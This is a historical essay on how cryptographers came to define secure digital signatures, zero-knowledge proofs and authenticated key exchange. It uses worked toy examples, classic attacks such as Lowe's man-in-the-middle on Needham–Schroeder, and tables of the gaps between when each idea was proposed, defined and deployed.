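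This works for keys of any size, because the signature on a product is the product of the signatures. A forger who wants a signature on a particular message can split it into two random-looking factors modulo $n$ and ask the signer to sign those. An even easier forgery requires no help from the signer, but the forger cannot choose the message. The forger picks a signature first, say 5, and computes $5^3 = 125$, which is 26 modulo $n$. So 5 is a valid signature on 26.

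Neither forgery reveals $d$ or the factors of $n$, so whether RSA signatures are secure depends on what "secure" means. The usual remedy was to accept only messages that contained a long checksum, which a message forged this way would be very unlikely to have.

### Two scales

In 1984, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, in *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem*, separated what a forger can do from what a forger achieves. The full version, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, keeps the same two scales. A forger may have only the public key, or may also see some signatures. They distinguish four attacks of the latter kind, from weakest to strongest:

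- In a known-message attack, the forger sees signatures on messages that it did not choose.
- In a generic chosen-message attack, the forger chooses a list of messages without reference to the signer's public key.
- In a directed chosen-message attack, the forger chooses the list after seeing the public key but before seeing any signatures.
- In an adaptive chosen-message attack, the forger can choose each message in the light of the signatures it has already received.

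They also distinguish four kinds of break, from most to least serious:

- A total break gives the forger the secret key.
- Universal forgery gives it an efficient way to sign any message, with or without the key.
- Selective forgery gives it a signature on one particular message chosen in advance.
- Existential forgery gives it a signature on at least one new message, which may be nonsense.

Goldwasser and colleagues then went through eleven earlier proposals and found that ten were forgeable in some sense. The results fall into five groups:

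| Worst known break | What the forger needed | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Universal forgery | Public key only | Merkle–Hellman (1978), Shamir (1978), Ong–Schnorr–Shamir (1984), Okamoto–Shiraishi (1985) |
| Total break | Directed chosen-message attack | Rabin (1979), Williams (1980), Lieberherr (1981) |
| Selective forgery | Directed chosen-message attack | RSA (1978), ElGamal (1984) |
| Existential forgery | Public key only | Diffie and Hellman's general method (1976) |
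| None known | – | Goldwasser–Micali–Yao (1983) |

Some of the broken schemes had come with proofs. Recovering the secret key of the Ong–Schnorr–Shamir scheme was provably as hard as factoring, even with an adaptive attack, but John Pollard found a way to sign any message without recovering the key. Rabin's scheme had a proof that selective forgery was as hard as factoring, but the proof assumed that the forger could not choose which messages the signer signed. A forger who could choose them could recover the key. Both proofs were correct, but the first ruled out too narrow a kind of break and the second considered too weak an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues complained that people had called schemes "secure" without specifying the attack, and thought it unsurprising that unforeseen attacks later broke them.

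### The definition

The strictest requirement on these two scales is that a forger using the strongest attack cannot achieve even the least serious break. Cryptographers call this existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack.

An adaptive attack is plausible in practice because a notary public, for example, has to sign more or less whatever documents people bring. The definition also rules out forged signatures on nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues admit that such a forgery may be only a minor nuisance, but a message that is nonsense to one application can be meaningful to another. Pointcheval and Stern (2000), in *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures*, give the example of certifying a cryptographic key, which looks random even when it is genuine.

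A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. One generates a matching public key $PK$ and secret key, one signs, and a third, $V$, checks signatures. Generate a pair of keys with security parameter $k$ and give $PK$ to a forger, which is any algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The forger requests signatures on messages $m_1, \dots, m_q$, choosing each one after it sees the previous signatures. It then outputs a message $m^*$ and a purported signature $s^*$. The scheme is secure if, for every such forger and every polynomial $Q$, it is true for all sufficiently large $k$ that

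$$\Pr[V(s^*, m^*, PK) = \text{true and } m^* \notin \{m_1, \dots, m_q\}] < \frac{1}{Q(k)}$$

The probability is taken over the random choices made by the key generator, the signer and the forger. Requiring $m^*$ to be new rules out requesting a signature and handing it back, which Goldwasser and colleagues compare to photocopying a signed document. Unmodified RSA fails the test because a forger can always win by requesting signatures on 2 and 3 and outputting 6 with the product of the two signatures.

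The 1984 version already contains both scales, the adaptive attack, and the rule that the message must be new. The journal version defines the probabilities more exactly, especially by including the random choice of the public key, on which the proof depends. The core is unchanged, so the definition dates from 1984.

### The paradox

There was a well-known argument that no scheme could both resist adaptive attacks and have a proof that forging was as hard as factoring. Such a proof would contain a reduction, a procedure that factors the signer's $n$ by calling a forging program whenever it needs a signature. But an adaptive attacker can get signatures from the signer on request. The attacker could therefore run the same procedure, send every request to the signer instead, and factor $n$, which would break the scheme.

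Rabin's scheme has this problem. A signature on $m$ is a square root of $m$ modulo $n$, and, as with Rabin's encryption scheme, anyone who can get such roots on request can factor $n$. With $n = 33$, an attacker can pick 5 and ask the signer to sign $5^2 = 25$. The signer cannot tell which root the attacker started from and may return 16, since $16^2 = 256$ is also 25 modulo 33. The greatest common divisor of $5 + 16 = 21$ and 33 is 3, so the attacker has factored $n$. Rabin knew of the attack, which works about half the time, and suggested that the signer add random padding to each message. This stops the attack but invalidates the proof, because forging a signature no longer means finding a root of a number someone else picked.

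Hugh Williams published the general argument in 1980. Goldwasser and colleagues describe him as "misled by Rivest". Rivest was later one of the three people who refuted the argument.

The mistake was to assume that the signer could replace the forging program. A forging program has to work for many public keys, but a signer signs under only one. Goldwasser and colleagues added a random number $r$ to the public key and made every signature depend on it. Their reduction chooses its own $r$ and gives it to the forger. An attacker cannot do the same with the real signer, whose $r$ is already fixed.

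Choosing $r$ helps the reduction because the signatures form a tree with $r$ at its root. The signer uses the secret key to extend the tree down from the root, while the reduction uses public functions to build it up from the leaves and publishes the number it reaches as $r$. This number is just as random as a real one, and the reduction can answer the forger's requests without knowing the factors of $n$, the number it is trying to factor. A signature on a new message has to depart from the prepared tree somewhere, which can lead to what the paper calls a claw. In the version based on factoring, a claw is a pair of suitable numbers $x$ and $y$ for which $x^2$ and $4y^2$ leave the same remainder modulo $n$. Then $n$ divides $(x + 2y)(x - 2y)$, and the greatest common divisor of $x + 2y$ and $n$ is a factor of $n$. For $n = 77$, the numbers 9 and 1 form a claw, because 81 and 4 both leave remainder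 4, and $9 + 2 = 11$ divides 77.

If researchers believe a goal is impossible, they could well delay defining it, since they gain little by formalizing something that apparently no scheme can achieve. They may settle for a weaker goal, as Goldwasser, Micali and Yao did in 1983 when they proved that their scheme resisted existential forgery by a generic chosen-message attack and left adaptive attacks open. The stronger definition then appeared together with a scheme that met it.

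But the paradox can't explain most of the eight years. It first surfaced in Rabin's 1979 paper, and it didn't prevent anyone from writing down the definition without a scheme that met it. Goldwasser and Micali worked out how to define secure encryption only after six of the eight years had passed, and they defined secure signatures two years later. The lack of a method for making definitions probably mattered more than the belief that secure signatures were impossible, though the two overlapped for about three years and we can't separate their effects from the dates alone.

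### Acceptance and later additions

Theorists adopted the definition quickly. In *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function*, presented at a 1988 conference, Bellare and Micali (1990) use "secure" as Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest defined it. They concede that this definition may be stricter than practice requires, because a real enemy might see a few signatures but not get to choose the messages. Their scheme removed the reliance on factoring and could use any trapdoor permutation, a one-to-one trapdoor function.

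In 1990, Rompel's *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* proved that secure signatures exist exactly when one-way functions exist. One-way functions, which Lamport's scheme uses, are therefore the weakest assumption that suffices. The proof that they are necessary takes only a few lines. Key generation is a function from random bits to a public key. Anyone who could reverse it would obtain a working secret key and could forge signatures, so in a secure scheme this function must be one-way. Rogaway's test of a definition is whether people say interesting things with it, and the definition of secure signatures did very well by that test.

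The 1984 definition had less immediate influence on practice. As late as 2000, Pointcheval and Stern observed that if a scheme had survived several years of attacks, people often treated that as a kind of validation, and that provable security often made schemes much less efficient. By treating the hash function, which condenses a message before signing, as perfectly random, they were able to give security arguments under that definition for efficient schemes, including a slight variation of ElGamal's.

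Cryptographers later added a stricter definition called strong unforgeability. In the toy version of Rabin's scheme, 16 is a signature on 25, but so is $33 - 16 = 17$, and anyone can do that subtraction. Producing the second signature isn't a forgery under the 1984 definition, because the signer did approve the message. Strong unforgeability counts it as a forgery, which matters if a system uses the signature itself to identify a transaction.

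Work on signatures that resist quantum computers has drawn attention to other properties. Unforgeability leaves them out because its game assumes that the signer generated the keys honestly. One is exclusive ownership, meaning nobody can create a new public key under which someone else's signature is also valid. Another is that even a dishonest signer cannot make one signature valid for two messages. Designers can require these properties in addition to unforgeability, without changing the forger's game.

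Blind signatures, which David Chaum introduced in 1982 for electronic cash, did need a new definition. A bank signs a coin without seeing it, so every coin carries a signature on a message the bank never knowingly approved. Pointcheval and Stern's definition requires that a user who has taken part in $\ell$ signings cannot produce $\ell + 1$ valid signatures. They knew of no earlier formal definition, and theirs appeared at a conference in 1996, fourteen years after Chaum's proposal. Blind signatures are better counted as a separate primitive, since their procedure and goal both differ from those of ordinary signatures.

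### Dates and gaps

The earliest users of signatures worked on nuclear security. Gustavus Simmons, head of mathematics at the US Sandia National Laboratories, wanted sensors that could monitor a nuclear test ban from foreign soil. If a sensor signed its readings, the host country could read them but not alter them. Diffie reports that Sandia announced an RSA circuit board for this purpose in 1979, but does not say when anyone installed one. Sandia also built an entry-control system with badges that stored the holder's hand measurements and weight in protected form. Simmons considered this the first documented use of public-key cryptography. The system was in use by about 1980, though it is unclear which algorithm it used.

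Commercial products took longer. Racal-Milgo's encryption device used RSA only to exchange keys. MailSafe, a program for encrypting and signing email, first shipped in July 1986, according to Bidzos (2022) in *Inside the Encryption Wars 1985-2000*. Bidzos ran RSA Data Security, which sold MailSafe and had nearly run out of money in 1985 because the market was less ready than the company's founders had thought.

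There is a case for dating the first definition to 1983, when Goldwasser, Micali and Yao already ruled out existential forgery, though only for the weaker attack. But whereas the basic definition of encryption still assumes the weaker attack, later authors took the adaptive attack as part of what "secure" means for signatures, so 1984 is the better date for the accepted definition. Dating from the journal version, which reached the editors in August 1985 and appeared in April 1988, would add four years. The gaps, in years, are:

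| Start event | To the 1983 definition | To the 1984 definition | To the 1988 journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open proposal, 1976 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Sandia's badges, about 1980 | about 3 | about 4 | about 8 |
| First shipments of MailSafe, 1986 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

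## Zero-knowledge proofs, defined in the paper that proposed them

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) both proposed and defined zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that their conclusion is true. The gap between open proposal and definition is therefore zero. Diffie and Hellman could ask for a digital signature without defining one because everyone knew what a signature on paper was for, but nobody had a similar model for a zero-knowledge proof.

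Most proofs reveal more than the truth of a statement. You can prove that a number is the product of two primes by naming the primes, but then the person checking the proof also learns the factorization. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to measure this extra knowledge. Shannon's information theory could not measure it, because a number determines its own factors, so naming them adds no information in Shannon's sense. A hundred random bits contain a hundred bits of information but no knowledge, since anyone can toss coins. Whether a message conveys knowledge depends on what its recipient could feasibly have computed alone.

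The 1985 paper illustrates this with a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could make up conversations just like the ones the officer would provide, calling would be pointless. An algorithm that makes up such conversations is called a simulator. Without a simulator, a designer has no way to check whether a protocol ensures that "the verifier learns nothing more", so that goal is hardly usable.

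### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A prover $P$ and a verifier $V$ exchange messages about a statement $x$ of length $|x|$. The verifier can toss coins but must run in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. Let $L$ be the set of true statements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. For every $k$ and all sufficiently long $x \in L$,

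$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after interacting with } P] \geq 1 - |x|^{-k}$$

Soundness means that no prover, whatever strategy $P^*$ it uses, can convince the verifier of a false one. For every $k$ and all sufficiently long $x \notin L$,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after interacting with } P^*] \leq |x|^{-k}$$

Zero knowledge protects the prover. The verifier's view consists of its own coin tosses and all the messages. For every polynomial-time verifier $V^*$, including those that break the rules, there must be a polynomial-time simulator $S$ that works without the prover. For every polynomial-time distinguisher $D$, every $c > 0$ and all sufficiently long $x \in L$,

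$$\left|\Pr[D(\mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x)) = 1] - \Pr[D(S(x)) = 1]\right| < |x|^{-c}$$

This applies the indistinguishability test from encryption to conversations. If the real and simulated conversations have exactly the same distribution, the proof is perfectly zero-knowledge.

It matters that the condition covers dishonest verifiers. Suppose a prover wants to show that $y$ is not a square modulo $N$. The verifier tosses a coin to choose between sending a random square and sending $y$ times a random square, and the prover says which it was. If $y$ were a square, the two kinds of number would look the same and the prover could only guess. An honest verifier learns only the result of its own coin toss. But Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, that a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 and find out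 whether 42 is a square, which it may have no feasible way to compute itself. Their full protocol prevents this by making the verifier show that it knows how it produced the number.

### Proving that a number is a square

The protocol for proving that a number is a square is simpler. Suppose a prover claims that 23 is a square modulo 77 and knows that 10 is a root, since $10^2 = 100$ leaves a remainder of 23. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, finding such a root would be as hard as factoring. The prover could send the root, but that would give it away. Instead, the two parties repeat the following steps:

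1. The prover picks a random number $r$, say 6, and sends its square, $u = 36$.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1.
3. For 0, the prover sends $r$, which is 6. For 1, the prover sends $10r$, which is 60.
4. The verifier squares the answer. For 0, the result should be $u$. For 1, it should be $23u$, and indeed $60^2 = 3600$ and $23 \times 36 = 828$ both leave 58.

An honest prover always passes. Suppose a dishonest prover falsely claims that 6 is a square modulo 77. If $u$ and $6u$ were both squares, 6 would be one too, so the prover can answer at most one of the two challenges. It has to send $u$ before it sees the coin toss, so the verifier catches it at least half the time. The chance of passing $k$ rounds is at most $2^{-k}$, which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

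A cheat can survive a round by guessing the coin toss in advance, and the simulator uses the same trick. To fake a round about 23 when its guess is 1, it picks the final answer first, say 9, solves $23u = 9^2$ modulo 77 to get $u = 37$, and sends 37 to the verifier. If the verifier replies with 1, the simulator answers 9. If the reply is 0, the simulator resets the verifier to the start of the round and tries again. Because 23 is a square, $u$ is a random square whichever way the simulator guessed, so even a dishonest verifier can't make its reply depend on the guess. Each round takes two attempts on average, and the resulting conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

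Anyone can therefore produce a transcript that looks genuine without knowing the root. The live verifier, unlike a reader of the transcript, has reason to be convinced because it received $u$ before tossing the coin. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) contrasts this with a written proof, which any recipient can copy and use to convince others.

### Two years of rejections

In a historical talk, *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, Goldwasser traces the idea to mental poker, a way of playing cards over the telephone using encryption. At the end of a game, players proved they had been honest by revealing the factorizations behind their encrypted cards. Goldwasser and Micali wondered whether players could prove this without revealing the factorizations. Between 1983 and 1985 they submitted the work under a series of titles, beginning with "Proofs with untrusted oracles",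 and Rackoff joined them during that time. Conferences rejected it four times before one accepted it.

Micali tells a similar story in a note that Crépeau (1996) reprints in *Guest Editor's Introduction*. By April 1984, when Micali presented a related protocol in Paris, zero-knowledge proofs existed but were "systematically rejected by all conferences". Micali jokes that the most successful approach to the subject at the time was not to publish on it.

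The main gap starts with open publication, so these years should not count towards it, just as GCHQ's secret work did not count for encryption. But they make the gap of zero less impressive. The abstract of the first submission already described someone who wants to release a piece of information and "nothing more than strictly necessary", and Goldwasser recalls that the definitions improved from one submission to the next. If a conference had accepted the first draft, the gap might well have been a year or two.

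The count could also start earlier, with Manuel Blum's 1981 protocol for tossing a coin by telephone, which would make the gap four years. Blum wanted one player to prove that a number had a special form without revealing its factors. The 1989 journal version reports that a slightly modified form of this protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge, but that it is unclear how much the original reveals. However, 1985 is the better date for the general goal of revealing nothing, because Blum's goal was only to keep one particular secret.

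### Acceptance and repairs

The definition caught on quickly. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986), a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, referred the audience to that definition and gave no formal one of its own. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1986) extended zero knowledge from a few problems in number theory to every statement with a short, easily checked proof, assuming that secure encryption exists.

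They did this with a single puzzle, which is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. The prover randomly swaps the colors around and locks the color of each point in a box. The verifier picks a link and gets the keys to the boxes at its two ends. It sees two different colors chosen at random, which it could have made up itself. If no valid coloring exists, at least one link must join two points without showing two different valid colors, and enough rounds will almost certainly expose it. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes. A computer can translate any statement whose proof is easy to check into a coloring puzzle, so this protocol works for all such statements.

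The 1985 definition was still flawed because it assumed that the verifier starts with only the statement, while a real verifier may also have information from earlier interactions. In *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (1990), Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that a protocol could meet the definition and still leak knowledge when run twice. Roughly, their prover gives out a random-looking password that no efficient algorithm could find, and reveals a secret to any verifier that presents such a password. In a single run, the verifier has no password to present, and a simulator can replace the one it receives with random bits. In a second run, the verifier can present the password from the first and get the secret.

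Several groups independently found the repair around 1987. It gives the verifier and the simulator the same auxiliary input, a string $h$ that stands for anything the verifier already knows. The real view on $(x, h)$ and the simulated one must be indistinguishable for every $h$. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that protocols meeting this definition remain zero-knowledge when run one after another. They also found that every known protocol already met it, so the flaw seems to have done little damage. The existing simulators only sent messages to the verifier and reset it, as in the example above, so they worked whatever the verifier knew. Birrell and Vadhan (2010), in *Composition of zero-knowledge proofs with efficient provers*, later showed that even protocols meeting only the original definition remain zero-knowledge when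 repeated a fixed number of times, if the prover has limited computing power, as any real prover does.

Zero knowledge is harder to guarantee when several proofs run at once. To save time, a prover might send 20 values of $u$ together and receive 20 coin tosses in reply. The simulator would then have to guess all 20 tosses at once, which takes about a million tries. With 100 rounds it would need about $2^{100}$ tries, too many to finish. Goldreich (2003) notes that none of the known definitions guarantees that zero-knowledge protocols stay zero-knowledge when run in parallel. A server on the internet may also have many overlapping conversations, and resetting one can undo the simulator's progress on others. Dwork, Naor and Amit Sahai defined zero knowledge for such concurrent sessions in 1998. Their definition gives the verifier more opportunities but still requires a simulator, so it extends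 the 1985 definition.

### Proving that you know something

Some uses require a proof that you know a secret, not just that it exists. For example, proving that you know a number's factorization could identify you, but proving that it has one would be worthless because every whole number does. The 1985 paper suggested informally that a machine knows something if another algorithm could use the machine to compute it. In the earlier example, an algorithm could get the prover's answer to one challenge, reset the prover, and get its answer to the other. Dividing the second answer, 60, by the first, 6, gives the secret root, 10.

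Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987) formally defined a proof of knowledge in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, observing that several papers had used the idea without formally defining it. Their definition requires an algorithm, now called an extractor, that can recover the secret from any prover with a non-negligible chance of convincing the verifier, meaning at least $n^{-c}$ for some fixed $c$.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, pointed out that the 1987 definition required nothing when a prover's chance of success was neither negligible nor non-negligible. The chance might be $n^{-k}$, for instance, with $k$ small for some statements and arbitrarily large for others. Researchers had nonetheless relied on the definition in arguing that certain encryption schemes were secure. Bellare and Goldreich proposed that the extractor should always succeed, but could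 take longer when the prover is less likely to convince the verifier.

Micali describes the protocol presented in Paris in 1984 as the first zero-knowledge proof of knowledge. A definition of proofs of knowledge came three years after that presentation, and the one that Bellare and Goldreich considered satisfactory came eight years after it.

### From smart cards to Zcash

The first practical use was identification. Someone who types a PIN into a dishonest terminal gives it away. In the scheme that Fiat and Shamir published in 1986, a smart card instead proves that it holds a secret without revealing it. Feige and colleagues estimated that their version was about a hundred times faster than identification with RSA, which made it practical for the weak processors in smart cards. The article *Zero Knowledge* recounts how the US government put a secrecy order on the patent application.

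Pay television appears to have been the first large-scale application. VideoCrypt, which scrambled Sky's satellite channels in Britain from about 1990, used a Fiat–Shamir test to check that viewers' cards were genuine. Zcash, a digital currency launched in October 2016, uses zero-knowledge proofs for much more complicated statements. A user can prove that a payment is valid, including that the coins exist and are unspent, without revealing the payer, the recipient or the amount.

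The gaps, in years, are:

| Start event | To the 1985 definition | To the auxiliary-input definition, about 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Blum's coin-tossing protocol, 1981 | 4 | about 6 |
| First rejected submission, 1983 | 2 | about 4 |
| Open proposal, 1985 | 0 | about 2 |
| VideoCrypt, about 1990 | about −5 | about −3 |
| Zcash, 2016 | −31 | about −29 |

The accepted definition dates from 1985, since the repair kept the simulator and changed only what the verifier may know beforehand. The gaps between definition and deployment are less clear-cut than they look, because both systems also relied on later definitions. VideoCrypt's cards had to prove knowledge, which was not satisfactorily defined until about two years after the cards appeared. Zcash uses single-message proofs that are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Even so, Blum, Paul Feldman and Micali introduced and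 defined single-message zero knowledge in 1988, 28 years before Zcash.

### Whether the definition was made to order

Cryptographic protocols often require one party to convince another of something without revealing a secret, and a small group met that need within about two years of their first submission. They already had the indistinguishability test from their work on encryption, a test Diffie and Hellman did not have in 1976. The zero gap therefore doesn't show that good researchers can produce a definition whenever they need one.

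However, they seem to have settled on this goal partly because they could define it. Goldwasser says that defining knowledge was "too hard", so they defined zero knowledge instead. The 1985 paper did include a scale for amounts of knowledge. For example, if the reporter can fake a realistic conversation with probability 1/4, the police officer reveals at most two bits. That scale did not last, and in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (1994) Goldreich instead measures knowledge by how many questions a simulator would have to ask an outside source. He describes the results so far as preliminary. Zero knowledge was easier to define because the simulator only has to match the real conversation, so nobody has to decide how to measure a shortfall.

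Proofs of knowledge make a good comparison because many of the same people worked on them with the same tools, but a satisfactory definition took eight years. An identification scheme has to establish that the prover knows a secret, and researchers could not replace that requirement with something easier to define.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff were not free to choose just any goal they could define, though, because they wanted a zero-knowledge proof to replace a trusted person who confirms a statement partway through a larger protocol. Their first definition fell short of this because it ignored what the verifier already knew. Simulators later became the basis for defining secure joint computation in general, so their choice was fruitful. But this case is weak evidence that researchers could have defined a goal set by someone else just as quickly.

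## Key exchange, first defined after seventeen years and still with several definitions

In practice, two computers communicating privately usually agree on a temporary secret, called a session key, and encrypt that one conversation with it. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper included a way to do this key exchange over a public line. Everyone knows a prime $p$ and a number $g$. Alice picks a secret $x$ and sends $g^x \bmod p$, and Bob picks a secret $y$ and sends $g^y \bmod p$. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret, and both get $g^{xy} \bmod p$. With $p = 11$, $g = 2$, $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, Alice sends 8 and Bob sends 5. Alice then computes $5^3 \bmod 11$ and Bob computes $8^4 \bmod 11$, and both get 4. Cryptographers believe that with a large enough prime, finding the key from the two messages is infeasible.

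This protects Alice and Bob only from someone who just listens. An attacker who can replace their messages can agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, then read everything they send while passing it along. Each party therefore needs to know who is at the other end.

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed protocols for key exchange. They assumed that an intruder could alter, copy and replay messages on every line, and called this extreme view "the only safe one". But they described their goals only informally. For example, Alice's first message to Bob had to be comprehensible only to him and show him that it came from her.

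Their first protocol relies on a trusted server. The server gives Alice a new session key and a sealed copy of it, which only Bob can open, and Alice forwards the copy. To check that the copy isn't an old recording, Bob sends a random number encrypted with the session key and expects that number minus one in return. In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out that this check fails if an old session key has leaked. An attacker who has the key and a recording of the sealed copy can replay the copy and answer Bob's challenge. According to *Authentication Revisited*, the attacker could go on impersonating Alice indefinitely.

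### An attack that took seventeen years to find

The second protocol uses public keys. Once Alice and Bob have each other's keys, it has only three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number $N_A$, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends back $N_A$ and his own random number $N_B$, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice returns $N_B$, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so the return of $N_A$ should convince Alice that she is talking to Bob. Likewise, the return of $N_B$ should convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that Bob can be wrong. The attacker, Mallory, is an ordinary user of the network with a key of her own, and the attack begins when Alice contacts her:

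1. Alice sends Mallory her name and $N_A$, encrypted with Mallory's key.
2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob.
3. Bob believes Alice is calling and replies with $N_A$ and $N_B$, encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory can't read the reply, so she forwards it to Alice.
4. Alice finds $N_A$ in it, as she expected, and returns $N_B$ to Mallory, encrypted with Mallory's key.
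5. Mallory now knows $N_B$ and sends it to Bob, encrypted with his key.

Bob is now convinced that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can ask him to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Mallory's. She can include $N_A$ and $N_B$ as proof of identity, as earlier authors had suggested. The attack doesn't break any encryption. Lowe prevents it by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice can see that the reply she received from Mallory came from Bob.

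Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, reports finding a flaw that had been in a well-known, three-message protocol for seventeen years. He used FDR, a program that checks whether a system conforms to a specification. Using such a program requires stating exactly what the protocol should achieve, so the attack is good evidence for the value of precise goals, but not for any particular cryptographic definition. A definition of key exchange had existed since 1993, but it did not yet cover public keys.

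### The eleven years after 1982

Bellare and Rogaway wrote in *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (1993) that both problems had until then "lacked even a meaningful definition". Practitioners had published hundreds of papers on them, and an alarming share of the proposed protocols turned out to be flawed. Theorists had defined encryption, pseudorandom generators and signatures by 1985, and many thought they had dealt with all the basic primitives.

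The lack of a method for making definitions can explain the delay only up to 1982. Rogaway gives one reason for the other eleven years in a story about working at IBM. The security architects there were preoccupied with Kerberos, a login system for networks, but nobody could tell him what problem it solved. He concluded that either they were "nuts" or there was a real goal that nobody had defined, and he assumed the latter. Kerberos was based on Needham and Schroeder's first protocol, according to O'Reilly's *The Needham-Schroeder Protocol*.

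Key exchange was also technically hard to define. The definition of zero knowledge assumes that messages arrive as sent and that one of the parties may cheat. In key exchange, Alice and Bob are honest but an adversary controls the network. Each of them may be running many conversations, or sessions, at once, and the adversary can use one session to attack another, as Mallory did. If every message passes through the adversary, it is not obvious what it means for Alice to have talked to Bob.

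Bellare and Rogaway observed that an adversary who relays every message faithfully does no more harm than a wire. They therefore called a protocol secure for authentication if, except with negligible probability, an adversary can make a party accept only by relaying messages faithfully. Two groups of protocol designers had already come close to this idea. Ray Bird and colleagues had catalogued attacks that mix sessions, and Diffie, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener had described "matching" runs of a protocol without giving a formal definition.

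### The adversary's four queries

The model is easiest to follow in the later form that Rogaway presents. Write $\Pi_i^s$ for session $s$ of party $i$. Sessions never communicate directly, and everything goes through the adversary, which can make four kinds of query:

- $\mathrm{Send}(i, s, M)$ delivers the message $M$ to a session and returns its reply. The adversary also sees whether the session has accepted, meaning that it now has a session key. A Send query can start a new session too.
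- $\mathrm{Reveal}(i, s)$ returns the session key of a session that has accepted. This represents a leaked key.
- $\mathrm{Corrupt}(i, K)$ returns party $i$'s long-term keys and the private state of all its sessions. The adversary can also use it to replace the party's keys with $K$.
- $\mathrm{Test}(i, s)$ is the challenge. In game 1 it returns the session's real key, and in game 0 it returns a random key from the same distribution.

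The adversary outputs 1 if it guesses that the key was real. As with a pseudorandom generator, its advantage is how much more likely it is to output 1 in game 1 than in game 0.

As it stands, this definition would make every working protocol insecure. The adversary can relay all the messages between Alice and Bob, use Reveal to get Bob's key, and then use Test on Alice's session. Alice and Bob have the same key, so the adversary outputs 1 if the two answers match. With 128-bit keys, its advantage is $1 - 2^{-128}$. It could also win by using Reveal on Alice's own session or by corrupting Alice or Bob.

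The definition therefore counts only tests of a fresh session. A session is fresh if it has accepted and the adversary has not revealed its key or its partner's key, or corrupted either party. The partner is the session at the other end, which is supposed to have the same key.

Denning and Sacco's attack still succeeds under these rules. The adversary lets Alice and Bob complete a session, reveals its key, and replays the sealed copy of that key to a new session of Bob's. The new session accepts the old key but counts as fresh, because it is not the partner of Alice's or Bob's earlier session. The adversary then tests the new session and recognizes the key.

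The test is strict enough to fail some protocols that have no clear attack. Needham and Schroeder's first protocol fails even without a leaked key, because Bob encrypts his challenge and Alice encrypts her answer with the session key. The adversary can decrypt both with the key it gets from Test and see whether the results differ by one. Versions of TLS (the protocol that secures web connections) before 1.3 failed for a similar reason, and some researchers proposed weaker definitions to accommodate them.

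The 1993 definition also requires two sessions to accept and agree on a key when the adversary relays everything faithfully. Otherwise, a protocol that never produced a key would count as secure. The original model was narrower than the later version because it had no Corrupt query, required the adversary to make its Test query last, and assumed that the parties started with a shared long-term key. *Key Agreement Protocols and their Security Analysis* (Blake-Wilson, Johnson and Menezes, 1997) extended the model to public keys and included corruption. Lowe's attack, with Mallory as a corrupted party, breaks authentication in this extended model because Bob's session accepts Alice as its partner although no session of hers was talking to Bob.

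### Partners and the last query

How a definition assigns partners determines which keys the adversary may reveal. *Falsifiability, Composability, and Comparability of Game-based Security Models for Key Exchange Protocols* (Brzuska, Cremers and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two extremes. If every session were a partner of every other, the adversary could not reveal any key, and a protocol that used closely related keys in different sessions could still count as secure. If no session had a partner, the relaying trick would defeat every protocol.

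Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 paper defined two sessions as partners if their conversations matched, meaning that each received what the other sent, except perhaps the last message. Rogaway says this worked but relied on something that seemed "fundamentally irrelevant". Suppose a protocol adds a bit to a message that the recipient ignores. If an adversary flips the bit in transit, the two sessions still have the same key but no longer match. The adversary can then reveal one session's key and test the other session, so adding the ignored bit makes a secure protocol insecure under this definition. As late as 2017, Yong Li and Sven Schäge found flaws of this kind in several published proofs.

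In their 1995 paper, Bellare and Rogaway required only that there be some function that could pick out each session's partner from the record of all messages. Rogaway regretted this almost immediately, because the idea was hard to explain and use. Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock note in *Examining Indistinguishability-Based Proof Models for Key Establishment Protocols* that even the function the 1995 paper gave for its own protocol was later found to be flawed. Proving a protocol insecure under this definition is also hard, because an attack has to work for every possible partner function.

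The third approach came out of discussions in 1995 with Erez Petrank and Rackoff, and appeared in a 2000 paper by Bellare, David Pointcheval and Rogaway. Each session outputs an identifier along with its key, and two sessions are partners if they have the same identifier, no other session has it, and each names the other's owner as its peer. This is simpler, but Choo and colleagues found that the paper's basic freshness rule effectively banned all Corrupt queries, which allowed an insecure protocol to satisfy the definition.

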